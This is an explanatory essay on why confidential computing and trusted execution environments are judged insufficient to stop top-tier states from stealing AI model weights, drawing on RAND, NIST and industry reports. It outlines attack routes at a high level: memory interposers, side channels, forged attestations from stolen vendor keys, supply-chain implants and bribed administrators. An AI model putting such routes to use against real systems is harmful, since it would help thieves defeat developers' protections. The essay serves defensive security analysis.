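# Why confidential computing is judged insufficient against state-level thieves of AI model weights

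## How trusted hardware guards model weights, and who the state-level thief is

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program normally has to decrypt data into memory to use it, and anyone who controls the machine can read it there. In confidential computing, the processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory should stay unreadable even to the operating system and the machine's operator. The processor also produces signed evidence of which code is running inside. Demand came first from organisations that wanted to move sensitive work onto rented cloud machines.

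AI developers want the same hardware to protect their models from theft. Many security specialists recommend it for this, but several of them also think it would not stop a leading state that had made the theft a top priority. How both can be true depends on what the thief wants, how the hardware protects it, and what kind of thief the specialists have in mind.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why they are the natural target for thieves. To build an equivalent model, a rival needs the training data, the algorithms and a great deal of computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who steals the weights needs only hardware to run the model and its architecture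 (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Running the model, known as inference, costs less than half a cent for about 750 words, according to RAND.

A thief therefore needs only a copy of the weights. The copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot recall it. The defender's only advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed than a password or a design document.

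### One model load, step by step

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out a reference design. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype that runs on Intel hardware in Microsoft's cloud. Both follow much the same sequence of steps, and each step requires the owner of the weights to trust somebody or something new.

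1. The owner encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage, while the decryption key stays with a separate key-release service. The design assumes that attackers can reach the storage. What the owner trusts here is the cipher, and the claim that nobody kept an unencrypted copy from training. A thief who takes the encrypted file can also sit on it for years in case the key turns up.

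2. A loader program on the host machine starts the protected environment. The loader needs no trust. The processor and its firmware do, because they enforce the isolation, encrypt the memory and switch off the debugging tools that would otherwise let an operator look inside. Engineers call the full set of parts that must work correctly the trusted computing base.

3. As the environment starts, the platform computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and settings, from the firmware up to the application. Any change to the code changes the hash. The owner trusts the component that does the hashing, and must also have good reason to approve the code behind the hash, since a hash identifies a program without showing whether it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want source code that all parties can audit, and preferably reproducible builds, in which several parties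 compile the same source and confirm that they get the same binary.

4. The environment generates a fresh pair of keys. It keeps the private key and places the public key in a report alongside the measurement, and the hardware signs the report with its attestation key. This signed statement is the attestation. It is worth something only if nobody has extracted the attestation key from the hardware.

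5. The key-release service verifies the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. In the NIST prototype this takes three services: one run by Intel evaluates the evidence and issues a token, a key broker compares the token with its policy, and a key management system applies a separate policy of its own. The owner now trusts all of these, plus everyone who can edit their policies. An attacker who has taken over an administrator's cloud account could simply grant himself the right to decrypt, without touching the hardware. A stale list is dangerous too. If the owner forgets to strike off an old version of the code with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, pass the check and exploit the flaw.

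6. The service encrypts the weight-decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it back. The host machine carries the message but cannot open it. Here the owner relies on the public key having come from inside a real protected environment, for which the only evidence is the attestation.

7. The environment decrypts the weights, and from this moment they exist in plaintext somewhere in the machine. Bartock and colleagues are careful about what they promise at this point: the key stays hidden "under normal operation", on a platform that is patched and has passed attestation.

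8. The weights move to the AI accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), over a connection that somebody with access to the machine could tap. They have to travel encrypted, and the accelerator needs its own isolation and its own attestation. The owner now trusts a second piece of hardware, often from a second vendor.

9. The inference code runs the model and answers requests. All the software in the environment can potentially reach the weights, including the operating system kernel and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, so the owner trusts all of it, and it has to process input from outside all day long.

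Security depends heavily on where the decryption key is kept. A key service run by the cloud provider is the most convenient option, but the provider, or anyone who has broken into it, can technically decrypt the weights. An owner who runs the service on separate machines avoids that problem but has to build the service securely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for the most dangerous models as effectively demanding a third option, in which the key service runs inside the TEE and the key never leaves it. They add that this is awkward to engineer because some current TEEs have no persistent storage for a key.

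### The chain of signatures

All of this depends on the key-release service being able to tell a genuine chip's signature from any other. It must do this without physically inspecting the machine, using only a message received over a network and a public key it already accepts as the vendor's.

A chain of signatures connects the device's report to the hardware vendor. The vendor uses its root key, directly or through intermediate keys, to sign a certificate stating that a particular attestation key belongs to a genuine device. The device signs the report with that attestation key, and the report ties the measurement to the freshly made public key. The service checks the chain from the report to the device's certificate, then to the vendor's root. If every signature is valid and the measurement is on the approved list, the service releases the key. The credibility of every attestation depends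 on the hardware and vendor keys at the far end of the chain, which are called the root of trust.

In *Elevating Security with Arm CCA*, Garcia-Tobin and Knight describe the same structure in general terms for confidential computing on Arm processors. A platform's makers must endorse each trusted hardware and software component in advance, with signatures that trace back to a certificate authority, and a verifier then checks the device's report against those endorsements. They concede that few customers can examine a vendor's security design themselves, and that until certification schemes mature, early users have to decide on their own which platforms to trust.

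An attestation's measurement describes the environment only as it was at startup, so it does not change if an attacker later takes over the approved program through a bug. The signature proves only that somebody used a particular key. Inferring that a sound, unmodified chip used it depends on the vendor's promise that the key cannot leak.

### Why the weights must appear in plaintext

Model weights must be decrypted before an ordinary chip can compute with them. A language model works by multiplying its input by its weights, layer after layer, and the chip needs the unencrypted values to do the multiplication. With memory encryption, the processor encrypts data it sends to memory and decrypts data it reads back, but its arithmetic circuits still work on plaintext.

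Homomorphic encryption is the known way around the problem. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is encrypted too. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed, but it has improved quickly since. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran Meta's Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (around a hundred words) in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100. Two months later You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported processing an encrypted prompt of the same length in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. That is still very slow for a short prompt and a small model; the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. *OpenPcc* (2026) classes cryptographic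 methods as impractical for large language models and TEEs as far more practical.

A bigger obstacle than speed may be that these systems encrypt the user's prompt but not the model's weights, which the server holds in plaintext and multiplies by the encrypted prompt. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and say they do not try to protect them. Encrypting the weights too would require multiplying pairs of encrypted numbers, which takes more computation. The faster results of 2026 therefore do little for a developer worried about theft. For now, a large model's weights have to be in plaintext somewhere while it runs, and the practical question is how small and well defended that place can be.

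### One protected environment or two

Designers have two main ways to arrange that place when the model runs on an accelerator. In the single-environment design, only the accelerator has a TEE. The key-release service checks the accelerator's own attestation and releases the key to it alone, so plaintext weights exist only inside the accelerator. The server's main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read.

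The two-environment design puts one TEE on the main processor and another on the accelerator. Software in the processor's TEE obtains the key, decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator, which decrypts them again. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* says that, on this path to a GPU, the data are encrypted while they cross the PCIe bus between processor and GPU, and appear in plaintext only in a region of GPU memory that hardware firewalls close off from the host.

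The second design gives a thief two targets, because a weakness in the server's main processor or its memory can expose the weights even if the accelerator is flawless. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, notes that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use this design, since their memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the main processor. As an alternative, it points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and the main processor is outside the trusted computing base.

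A weaker variant, for accelerators without confidential-computing features, extends the processor's TEE to include the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Large models complicate all of these designs because they are spread over many accelerators that constantly exchange data over fast links. Thiergart and colleagues want those links encrypted too.

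### The state-level attacker

How good all this has to be depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. OC1 is roughly one person with some training, several days and $1,000. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reproduce the definitions in full. The top three classes are these:

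| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal hacking groups and industrial spies; the class also includes insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies; the top states can run over 100 a year |
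| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Attackers at OC4 and above have larger budgets than those at OC3, and their teams also include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. They are backed by a state that can provide legal cover and intercept communications. Cost estimates are also misleading at this level because, as RAND points out, a state reuses the tools it builds. One more attack can therefore cost it far less than an outsider would pay to develop the attack from nothing.

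Each class of attacker has a matching security level. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can likely thwart most OC4 operations and, more cautiously, SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write WSL4 and WSL5 for weights specifically.) RAND's lists of measures for reaching these levels are informed estimates. Some of the experts it consulted thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

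The draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They think the likely target is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where the model is worth more inside the company than on sale to customers. They would keep the systems that touch the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated network segments each housed in a single building. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not currently possible. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), it says developers can now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models, provided they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

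Confidential computing ordinarily has a more modest goal than either level. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body behind the standard definition, aims to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". That may well be enough against a cloud provider's dishonest employee or a criminal gang looking for a quick return, but an attacker with a billion dollars and several years can justify more expensive attacks.

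The argument over whether trusted hardware can stop such an attacker concerns four routes to the weights. People with access to the server can attack the hardware directly, for instance by tapping the line between processor and memory. A state that steals a vendor's signing keys, or compels the vendor to use them, can produce valid attestations for environments that don't protect the weights. An implant placed in a chip or its firmware before delivery is there before the first measurement and may not show up in it. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the inference code to get the decrypted weights, even when the encryption and signatures work as designed.

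## The case that trusted hardware cannot stop a top-tier state

Most people who doubt that trusted hardware can stop a leading state still want developers to use it. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, led the 2024 study that recommended confidential computing for model weights. In an interview that summer, published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he called the technology "an incredible step forward" and urged chipmakers and AI companies to prioritize it. He said that RAND recommends it for SL4, but that he doesn't think it is "sufficient for some actors".

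Nevo worried that enthusiasts had started to treat confidential computing as a silver bullet. He listed what it leaves uncovered:

- Distillation and model extraction. An attacker sends the model a great many queries and uses the answers to train an imitation or to work out the weights, without ever touching the protected memory.
- Misuse of the model where it runs, since the system exists to answer queries.
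- Sophisticated physical attacks by someone who has long-term access to the machine or can open up the chip.
- Tampering in the hardware supply chain.
- Side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that can give away secrets. Nevo said that defending against them took extra measures that products did not yet include.
- The people who set up the system and sign the approved code.

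Some of what Nevo said about products is out of date. In 2024 Nvidia's H100 was the only GPU that supported confidential computing, and he thought it was not ready for wide use. Nvidia has since brought the feature to its Blackwell generation and now documents complete deployments in which a model provider's encrypted weights run on a customer's machines. The list itself is much less dated. Nevo pointed out that the H100's threat model, the set of attacks it was designed to resist, excluded physical attacks. Nvidia still excludes them, along with side channels.

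Even for SL4, the lower of the two state-level grades, RAND's conditions included a TEE that protects against physical attack. GPU implementations did not do this in 2024, so a developer who buys today's commercial product still lacks part of what RAND recommended, unless the building provides that protection.

### What commercial accelerators lack

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 (Thiergart et al.) also finds that newer commercial accelerators fall short of what SL5 needs. Blackwell relies on the main processor's TEE, so it cannot protect the weights by itself. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, whereas the draft calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory, where the weights are in plaintext.

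Thiergart and colleagues also describe a subtler gap, which they call composition attacks. The host machine directs an accelerator through a long series of small operations. Each operation may be signed and harmless on its own, but a hostile host could arrange them in an order that extracts the weights. Checking signatures one at a time would not catch this. They suggest two remedies: firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations, or larger fused programs verified as a whole. They do not yet know whether either would be practical for training, inference and research on a model's internals.

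The assessment of Blackwell relies on Nvidia's published descriptions, not laboratory tests, and a later chip could close some of these gaps. But chipmakers need years to add security features, and the task force behind the draft wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The task force lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question.

### What Nvidia excludes

Nvidia promises in its *Trust & Threat Model* that people with privileged access to the infrastructure should not see weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". That covers an administrator who tries to read the protected memory and a thief who copies files from a disk. Nvidia also names six things the protection does not cover, all of which a state could exploit. These exclusions are good evidence of the product's limits because a vendor has an incentive to describe its product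 favourably.

For a rough idea of how hard each would be, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the best available guide. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation in each attacker class would be to succeed with each of 38 kinds of attack. The closest matches for OC5, the top class, are these:

| Nvidia's exclusion | How a state could use it | RAND's estimate for OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious guest image (the software package that starts inside the TEE) from the model provider | Slip code into the developer's software before the developer approves it | Over 80%, for compromising code that an organisation builds on |
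| Vulnerable inference code | Exploit a flaw in the running program and read the decrypted weights | Over 80%, for flaws in machine-learning software and hardware |
| Compromised attestation or key-release administrator | Bribe or threaten the administrator into approving the state's own environment | Over 80%, for bribery and for extortion |
| Side channels | Work out a key from timing, power use or emissions | 40–60% |
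| Physical attack | Open the hardware or tap its connections | 40–60%, for penetrating hardware security |
| Logging of prompts and answers by the application | Collect the answers and train an imitation | 40–60%, for distillation |

Logging is mainly a danger to customers' data and only a weak route to the weights. The other five bear directly on theft.

Nvidia's list omits two of a state's best routes, which are stealing or commandeering the vendor's own keys and tampering with the chip before delivery. Nvidia sets out whom each party has to trust and for what, but it does not include the chipmaker among the parties, even though the owner of the weights has to trust it too. RAND's experts gave an OC5 operation a 40–60% chance of obtaining secret material, such as a signing key, that undermines a security protocol. They estimated the chance at 20–40% for deliberate backdoors in security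 products and at over 80% for compromise of an organisation's equipment or services.

### The argument in three premises

Nobody in this debate sets out the whole argument in one place, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. Confidential computing moves trust from many people and programs to a few components, which many customers share.
2. A top-tier state can subvert at least one of those components.
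3. One success gives the state a permanent copy of the weights.

If all of this is true, the owner of the weights cannot rely on trusted hardware to stop such a state. The state needs to break only one component, and it can choose the easiest and keep trying for years.

### Is trust concentrated in a few components?

This premise is the best supported of the three, because the technology is designed to concentrate trust. Every attestation depends on a vendor's keys, and chips of the same generation share a design and firmware. The draft SL5 standard would concentrate trust further in one respect. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so that someone who has taken over the host machine cannot replace the firmware. They also warn that anyone who can modify the firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths.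 Requiring signed firmware therefore makes the manufacturer's signing key far more valuable to steal.

Concentration also improves on what most developers would otherwise have. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of a company where fifty employees can read the weights and the employer is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. He said hundreds of people had access in 2024, even at the labs that took security most seriously. With confidential computing, nearly all of them could do their work without being able to read the weights.

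The same change affects a state differently. Bribing an engineer at one laboratory gets it that laboratory's weights at most, but a working attack on a widely used chip or a vendor's key could let it go after every customer who depends on that chip or key. So the premise is true, but it is a reason to use the technology against most thieves, and a reason to doubt it only when the attacker has the resources to go after the vendor or the design.

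### Can a state reach at least one of them?

RAND's estimates suggest that a top-tier state could probably defeat trusted hardware. Four of them concern the hardware most directly: penetrating hardware security, side channels and stolen secret material, each with a 40–60% chance of success, and deliberate backdoors, with 20–40%. If the four attempts are independent, the lowest figure in each range gives a chance of 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 83%, that at least one succeeds. This leaves out software flaws and bribery, for which the estimates are higher still. Since RAND collected these opinions, researchers have also published attacks on encrypted memory, including TEE.fail and DDRop.

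The 83% should not be taken literally. RAND told its experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, plus the specific defence the attack was meant to overcome. The estimates for penetrating hardware therefore assume that the hardware is protected, but not that armed guards surround the building. An attack also counted as a success if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if many steps remained. The attempts are not independent, since a well-guarded and shielded building makes both physical attacks and side channels harder. The experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and side channels were among the most disputed subjects.

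The estimates may also be too low. RAND assumes that states have kinds of attack unknown to outside specialists. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on public cases would miss them.

A developer can guard its own servers, but it cannot guard the vendor's signing keys or the factory that makes the chips. A state could target those even if the developer's own security were perfect. The most capable states could probably compromise them, though nobody outside those states can reliably estimate the odds.

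### Does one success yield a permanent copy?

The word "permanent" is hard to dispute, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Nevo noted that a thief can also remove safeguards built into the model by training it further. The copy may lose value as better models appear, but Nevo thought a theft could still be worth years of progress to a state trying to catch up with its rivals. The release of a more capable model a few months later also does little to reduce the risk that someone will use the stolen one to do something terrible.

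The weak point is the assumption that one success is enough, which makes this the weakest of the three premises. Subverting a component gives the state an ability, and it may still be several steps away from having the file:

- With a stolen vendor key, the state can forge an attestation. It also needs the encrypted weights and a key-release service that will answer its request.
- With a flaw in the inference code, it may be able to read the weights inside the machine, but it still has to get terabytes of data out.
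- For a physical attack, it needs someone or something close to the hardware.

Each remaining step gives the defender another chance. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting a weight enclave's outgoing bandwidth in hardware, so that copying the weights over the network would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

But limiting bandwidth does much less to protect a key. A typical 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, while the weights take up terabytes. RAND reports that many specialists think side channels carry too little data to leak a whole model, but a key is small enough. A state that already has a copy of the encrypted file needs only the key to decrypt it.

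How much a state gains from a forged attestation depends on where the encrypted weights are stored and who can request the key. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic already assumes that attackers can access the encrypted weights. If the key-release service also accepts requests over the internet, a forged attestation could be almost enough to steal the model. If the encrypted weights never leave a guarded network and the service accepts requests only from machines inside it, the same forgery gains the state much less.

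This limits the argument. It is a strong case against relying on attestation in rented cloud servers to keep out a top-tier state, but a much weaker one against using trusted hardware as one of several independent layers, as RAND recommends, because the state then has to defeat the other layers too. Two TEEs that rely on the same vendor's key would not count as independent layers.

### The view that nothing would be enough

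Some RAND experts went further than Nevo and thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In their view, trusted hardware fails, like every other defence, because a state with that much money, time and skill will find another way in whenever one is closed.

RAND notes that organisations with strong reasons to invest in security, including several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, have suffered severe breaches. Better chips also do nothing to stop a state from recruiting the people who approve the code. RAND's experts gave an OC5 operation more than an 80% chance of success with each of the five human espionage methods they considered, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

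However, this evidence is skewed, because the public hears about some of the defences that failed but almost never about operations that states abandoned. A list of famous breaches therefore cannot show that defence is hopeless. The experts' estimates for espionage assume an average company, without the vetting and two-person rules that a top-secret facility would use. Specialists with access to classified information may have better evidence, but they cannot publish it.

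RAND itself was more moderate. In 2024 it judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were not enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That left open the possibility of defending an isolated system, and by 2026 RAND thought developers could build one.

The two views lead to different decisions. If no defence can seriously hinder a top-priority operation, a developer who builds a sufficiently valuable model should plan on losing it, and the serious choices are whether to build it and how to limit the harm after a theft. If defences can at least delay the state by a year or two, they may be very valuable, because the stolen model would be further behind the best models by the time the state could use it.

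## The case that trusted hardware is a necessary layer

Defenders of trusted hardware argue that weights are much easier to steal without it, even if a top-tier state might still get them with it. They rarely promise that it will stop every thief. The industry's goal, that an attack on a TEE should not be "economically or logically viable", is about cost. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) states that goal, then concedes that some attackers, including nation states, may weigh costs differently and that there is no absolute security.

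### What a higher cost does to a state

In the simplest model, a thief goes ahead if p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, V is what the weights are worth to the thief and C is what the operation costs. Trusted hardware lowers p and raises C, which may be enough to deter a criminal gang hoping to make a few million dollars. But a state that valued the weights at $10 billion and had an even chance of getting them would break even at a cost of $5 billion, five times the budget RAND gives its top class of attacker, so cost alone would not deter it.

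States also have a limited supply of things that money can't quickly buy, such as agents in the right jobs and people with the rarest skills. If trusted hardware makes a laboratory too difficult for an OC4 team, the state has to use one of its few OC5 operations there and give up another target. It may decide to do that for one laboratory but not for five. This is probably the most useful way to interpret the cost-based goal when the attacker is a state. The argument assumes that the hardware defeats an OC4 team, which is doubtful while commercial GPUs lack protection against physical attack.

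### Fewer people and programs can read the weights

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory that holds the weights. The hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can read it too, as can the cloud provider's administrative tools. Jang points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that this exposes the weights to system administrators, the provider's employees and any intruder who takes over one of those layers.

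The Consortium argues for hardware because an attacker can get around the security of any layer by breaking into the one beneath it. Protection therefore has to start as low as possible, in the silicon. The owner of the weights then no longer has to trust the makers of the operating system, drivers and peripherals, or the service provider and its administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for the extreme case, in which the thief already controls every machine and network outside the TEE.

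Many people can be involved. Jang notes that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and ran its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people within the laboratories should have authorized access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested easing the conflict by letting staff use the weights only through narrow interfaces. A TEE can enforce such an interface even against the machine's own administrators.

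How many people this actually shuts out depends on how thoroughly the developer adopts the technology. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | What changes | Who may still get in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An existing virtual machine moves into a TEE unchanged | Anyone who can get the secrets sent to an unprotected machine, because nothing checks the attestation first |
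| 2 | The key-release service checks the attestation of the virtual machine | Staff who can log in remotely and change what runs, because the measurement leaves out the applications |
| 3 | The measurement covers the application, and remote logins and command shells are gone | Anyone who can exploit the approved program after it starts |

The Consortium does not count Level 1 as confidential computing, and it treats Level 3 as the baseline. Level 2 does a lot to keep out the cloud provider but much less to keep out the developer's own engineers. Many organisations are probably not at Level 3 yet. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a survey by the Consortium and the research firm IDC found that 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production, 57% were running pilots, and 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestations.

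### Remote theft becomes harder to repeat

Without a TEE, a remote intruder who steals one powerful administrator account may be able to read the memory of every server that account controls. A flaw in a common operating system is even more useful, since the same exploit may work at several companies. RAND reports prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. It expects the Chinese government to see most zero-days reported from China before anyone patches them, because Chinese law requires researchers to tell the state first.

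An attacker with dozens of zero-days can get through several layers of software. RAND therefore advises SL4 defenders not to trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and to build the essential protections into specialised hardware. Once a TEE is in place, a thief who controls the server's operating system still needs a flaw in the TEE or in the code inside it, help from a vendor, or someone with physical access to the machine.

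The attacks on encrypted memory published in 2025 show what the last of these involves. Two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek put the cost of the TEE.fail device at under $1,000, so getting it into the server is harder than affording it. For Battering RAM, which needs only brief access, SecurityWeek listed the likely attackers as rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, police, and people who could tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel. A state can find such people, but it may have to recruit someone new for each site, and any of them could report the approach.

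This argument has a serious gap. A thief who extracts an attestation key from a server he bought may be able to use it to impersonate a genuine machine without physical access to the developer's data centre. The argument is therefore much stronger for a developer that releases the decryption key only to machines it has registered than for one that accepts any chip with a valid signature.

### Without it, every other layer guards plaintext

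Without a TEE, the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of every server that runs the model. Guards, background checks and network monitoring can keep people away from that memory or stop them from taking data out, but anyone who gets past them can use the weights immediately. With a TEE, a thief who copies the server's main memory gets encrypted data and still has to decrypt it.

This matters because RAND requires independent security layers, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Several defences around the same unencrypted file may fail together if one administrator can switch them off. A TEE can also fail, but one administrator shouldn't be able to disable its protection.

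Still, calling trusted hardware "necessary" goes further than RAND did in 2024. Its report's SL4 list includes confidential computing "when available", but the report also describes ways to protect plaintext weights. One is to let researchers run any code they like on the server that holds the weights, but limit its output to 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of 1% of a one-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a severe burden on legitimate work.

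A limit that low might suit a research server, but a commercial service with millions of users sends out far more data. It also needs copies of the weights on many machines, often in other companies' buildings. The case that trusted hardware is necessary is strongest for this kind of service, because the alternatives are hardest to apply to it.

### Who holds this view, and on what basis

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study, including six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. They disagreed about a great deal, most of all about how to reach SL4 and SL5. RAND found "overwhelming agreement" on only two points, which many interviewees had raised independently. One was the importance of sound basic security infrastructure, and the other was confidential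 computing as "a strategic next step".

That is impressive support from a group that could not agree on how many people should have access to the weights. The experts were also judging where to invest. The technology was not ready for production at the time, so they could not have based their view on a record of stopping thefts from AI laboratories. Their agreement that it would be a major improvement is also compatible with Nevo's view that it won't stop every state.

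The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is similarly cautious. It divides the risks into those that come with the hardware and those that developers introduce by using it badly. Developers can do little about the hardware risks, such as a flaw in the chip or tampering at the vendor, beyond watching for disclosures and installing patches. RAND, though, recommends that developers aiming for SL5 also employ a team to look for unknown flaws. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, describes confidential computing as a promising technology to use "as part of a security system".

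The most systematic attempt to compare it with other priorities came a year later, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with five interviews and a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. They then brought together 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society), who added projects and scored the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area.

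Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance out of 68 projects, averaging 42.73 points. The three above it were a national strategy to deter AI theft (46.89), sharing government intelligence with AI companies (46.75) and frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do (46.00). Experts disagreed about confidential computing less than about any other project in the published table of leading priorities.

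Gekker and colleagues converted a score of 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100, so the ranking depends heavily on how many people gave the top score. For example, eleven scorers would produce an average of 42.73 if four gave a 5 and seven gave a 4. With so few scorers, one person changing a score could move a project several places. The small gaps between the top four therefore mean little, but the agreement that confidential computing matters looks solid.

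It did much worse on cost-effectiveness, with the lowest score in the same table, 0.02. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project scores badly if it is difficult or if many others are already working on it. The result is a reason for a small funder to fund something else, but it doesn't mean an AI company would waste money by adopting the technology. The experts were also scoring a proposal to *develop* "secure and production-ready" systems, so their scores are not an endorsement of the products on sale.

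In the same agenda, Gekker and colleagues write that the technology's current protections "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". To resist those attackers, they propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device with no operating system that would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside a sealed boundary. The experts ranked it eighth in importance. It is probably several years from production, and it would not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

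The agreement among these three documents comes partly from one circle of specialists, though a well-informed one. Nevo and Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, co-wrote both the 2024 study and the 2026 agenda, and Lahav's company co-wrote the 2025 paper. Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols, who also co-wrote the agenda, were among the experts RAND thanked in 2024.

Other laboratories reached similar conclusions. Jang cites a May 2024 post in which OpenAI called for trusted computing to extend to AI accelerators. The same month, Google DeepMind's safety framework listed confidential computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, as part of its highest security level. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told Jang that TPUs did not yet support it.

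### What vendors have added

Early GPU products did not encrypt the traffic between chips, a weakness that Nvidia began to address with its Blackwell generation. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and describes it as the first system to provide confidential computing across a whole rack.

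This should make tapping a cable inside the rack much less useful. It also removes a practical excuse for leaving the protection off, since a developer can now keep a very large model inside one protected system. But encrypted connections don't prevent flaws in the inference code or theft of Nvidia's signing keys, and VentureBeat itself says that hardware confidentiality alone "won't stop a determined adversary".

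Other work concerns who may unlock the weights after they leave the developer's servers. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the developer signs a list of conditions that a customer's machine must meet. A key broker then checks the machine's attestation and releases the decryption key as usual. It also issues a single-use challenge, so that nobody can replay an old attestation, and checks whether the vendor has revoked any certificates. If the conditions change later, the developer can refuse further access.

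OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying test suite makes 91 checks of the protocol's logic but does not verify GPU signatures. Passing all 91 shows that the software follows the specification, but a developer still has to test the actual hardware.

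The standard also can't detect a stolen attestation key, as Pogorelec notes, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved physical attacks. That limit is particularly important because the standard is meant for models that run on a customer's premises, where the customer can open the machines.

### How defenders answered the hardware attacks

After researchers published attacks on TEEs in 2025, several defenders replied that nothing important had changed. Flashbots, which uses TEEs in software for the Ethereum blockchain, said the attacks were consistent with its existing threat model and required no updates. It added that the TEE.fail researchers had attacked a test copy of its system in a laboratory, under conditions that did not represent the live system. Secret Labs, which develops a blockchain that also depends on TEEs, told its network's operators that they did not need to act and that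 no data or money was at risk.

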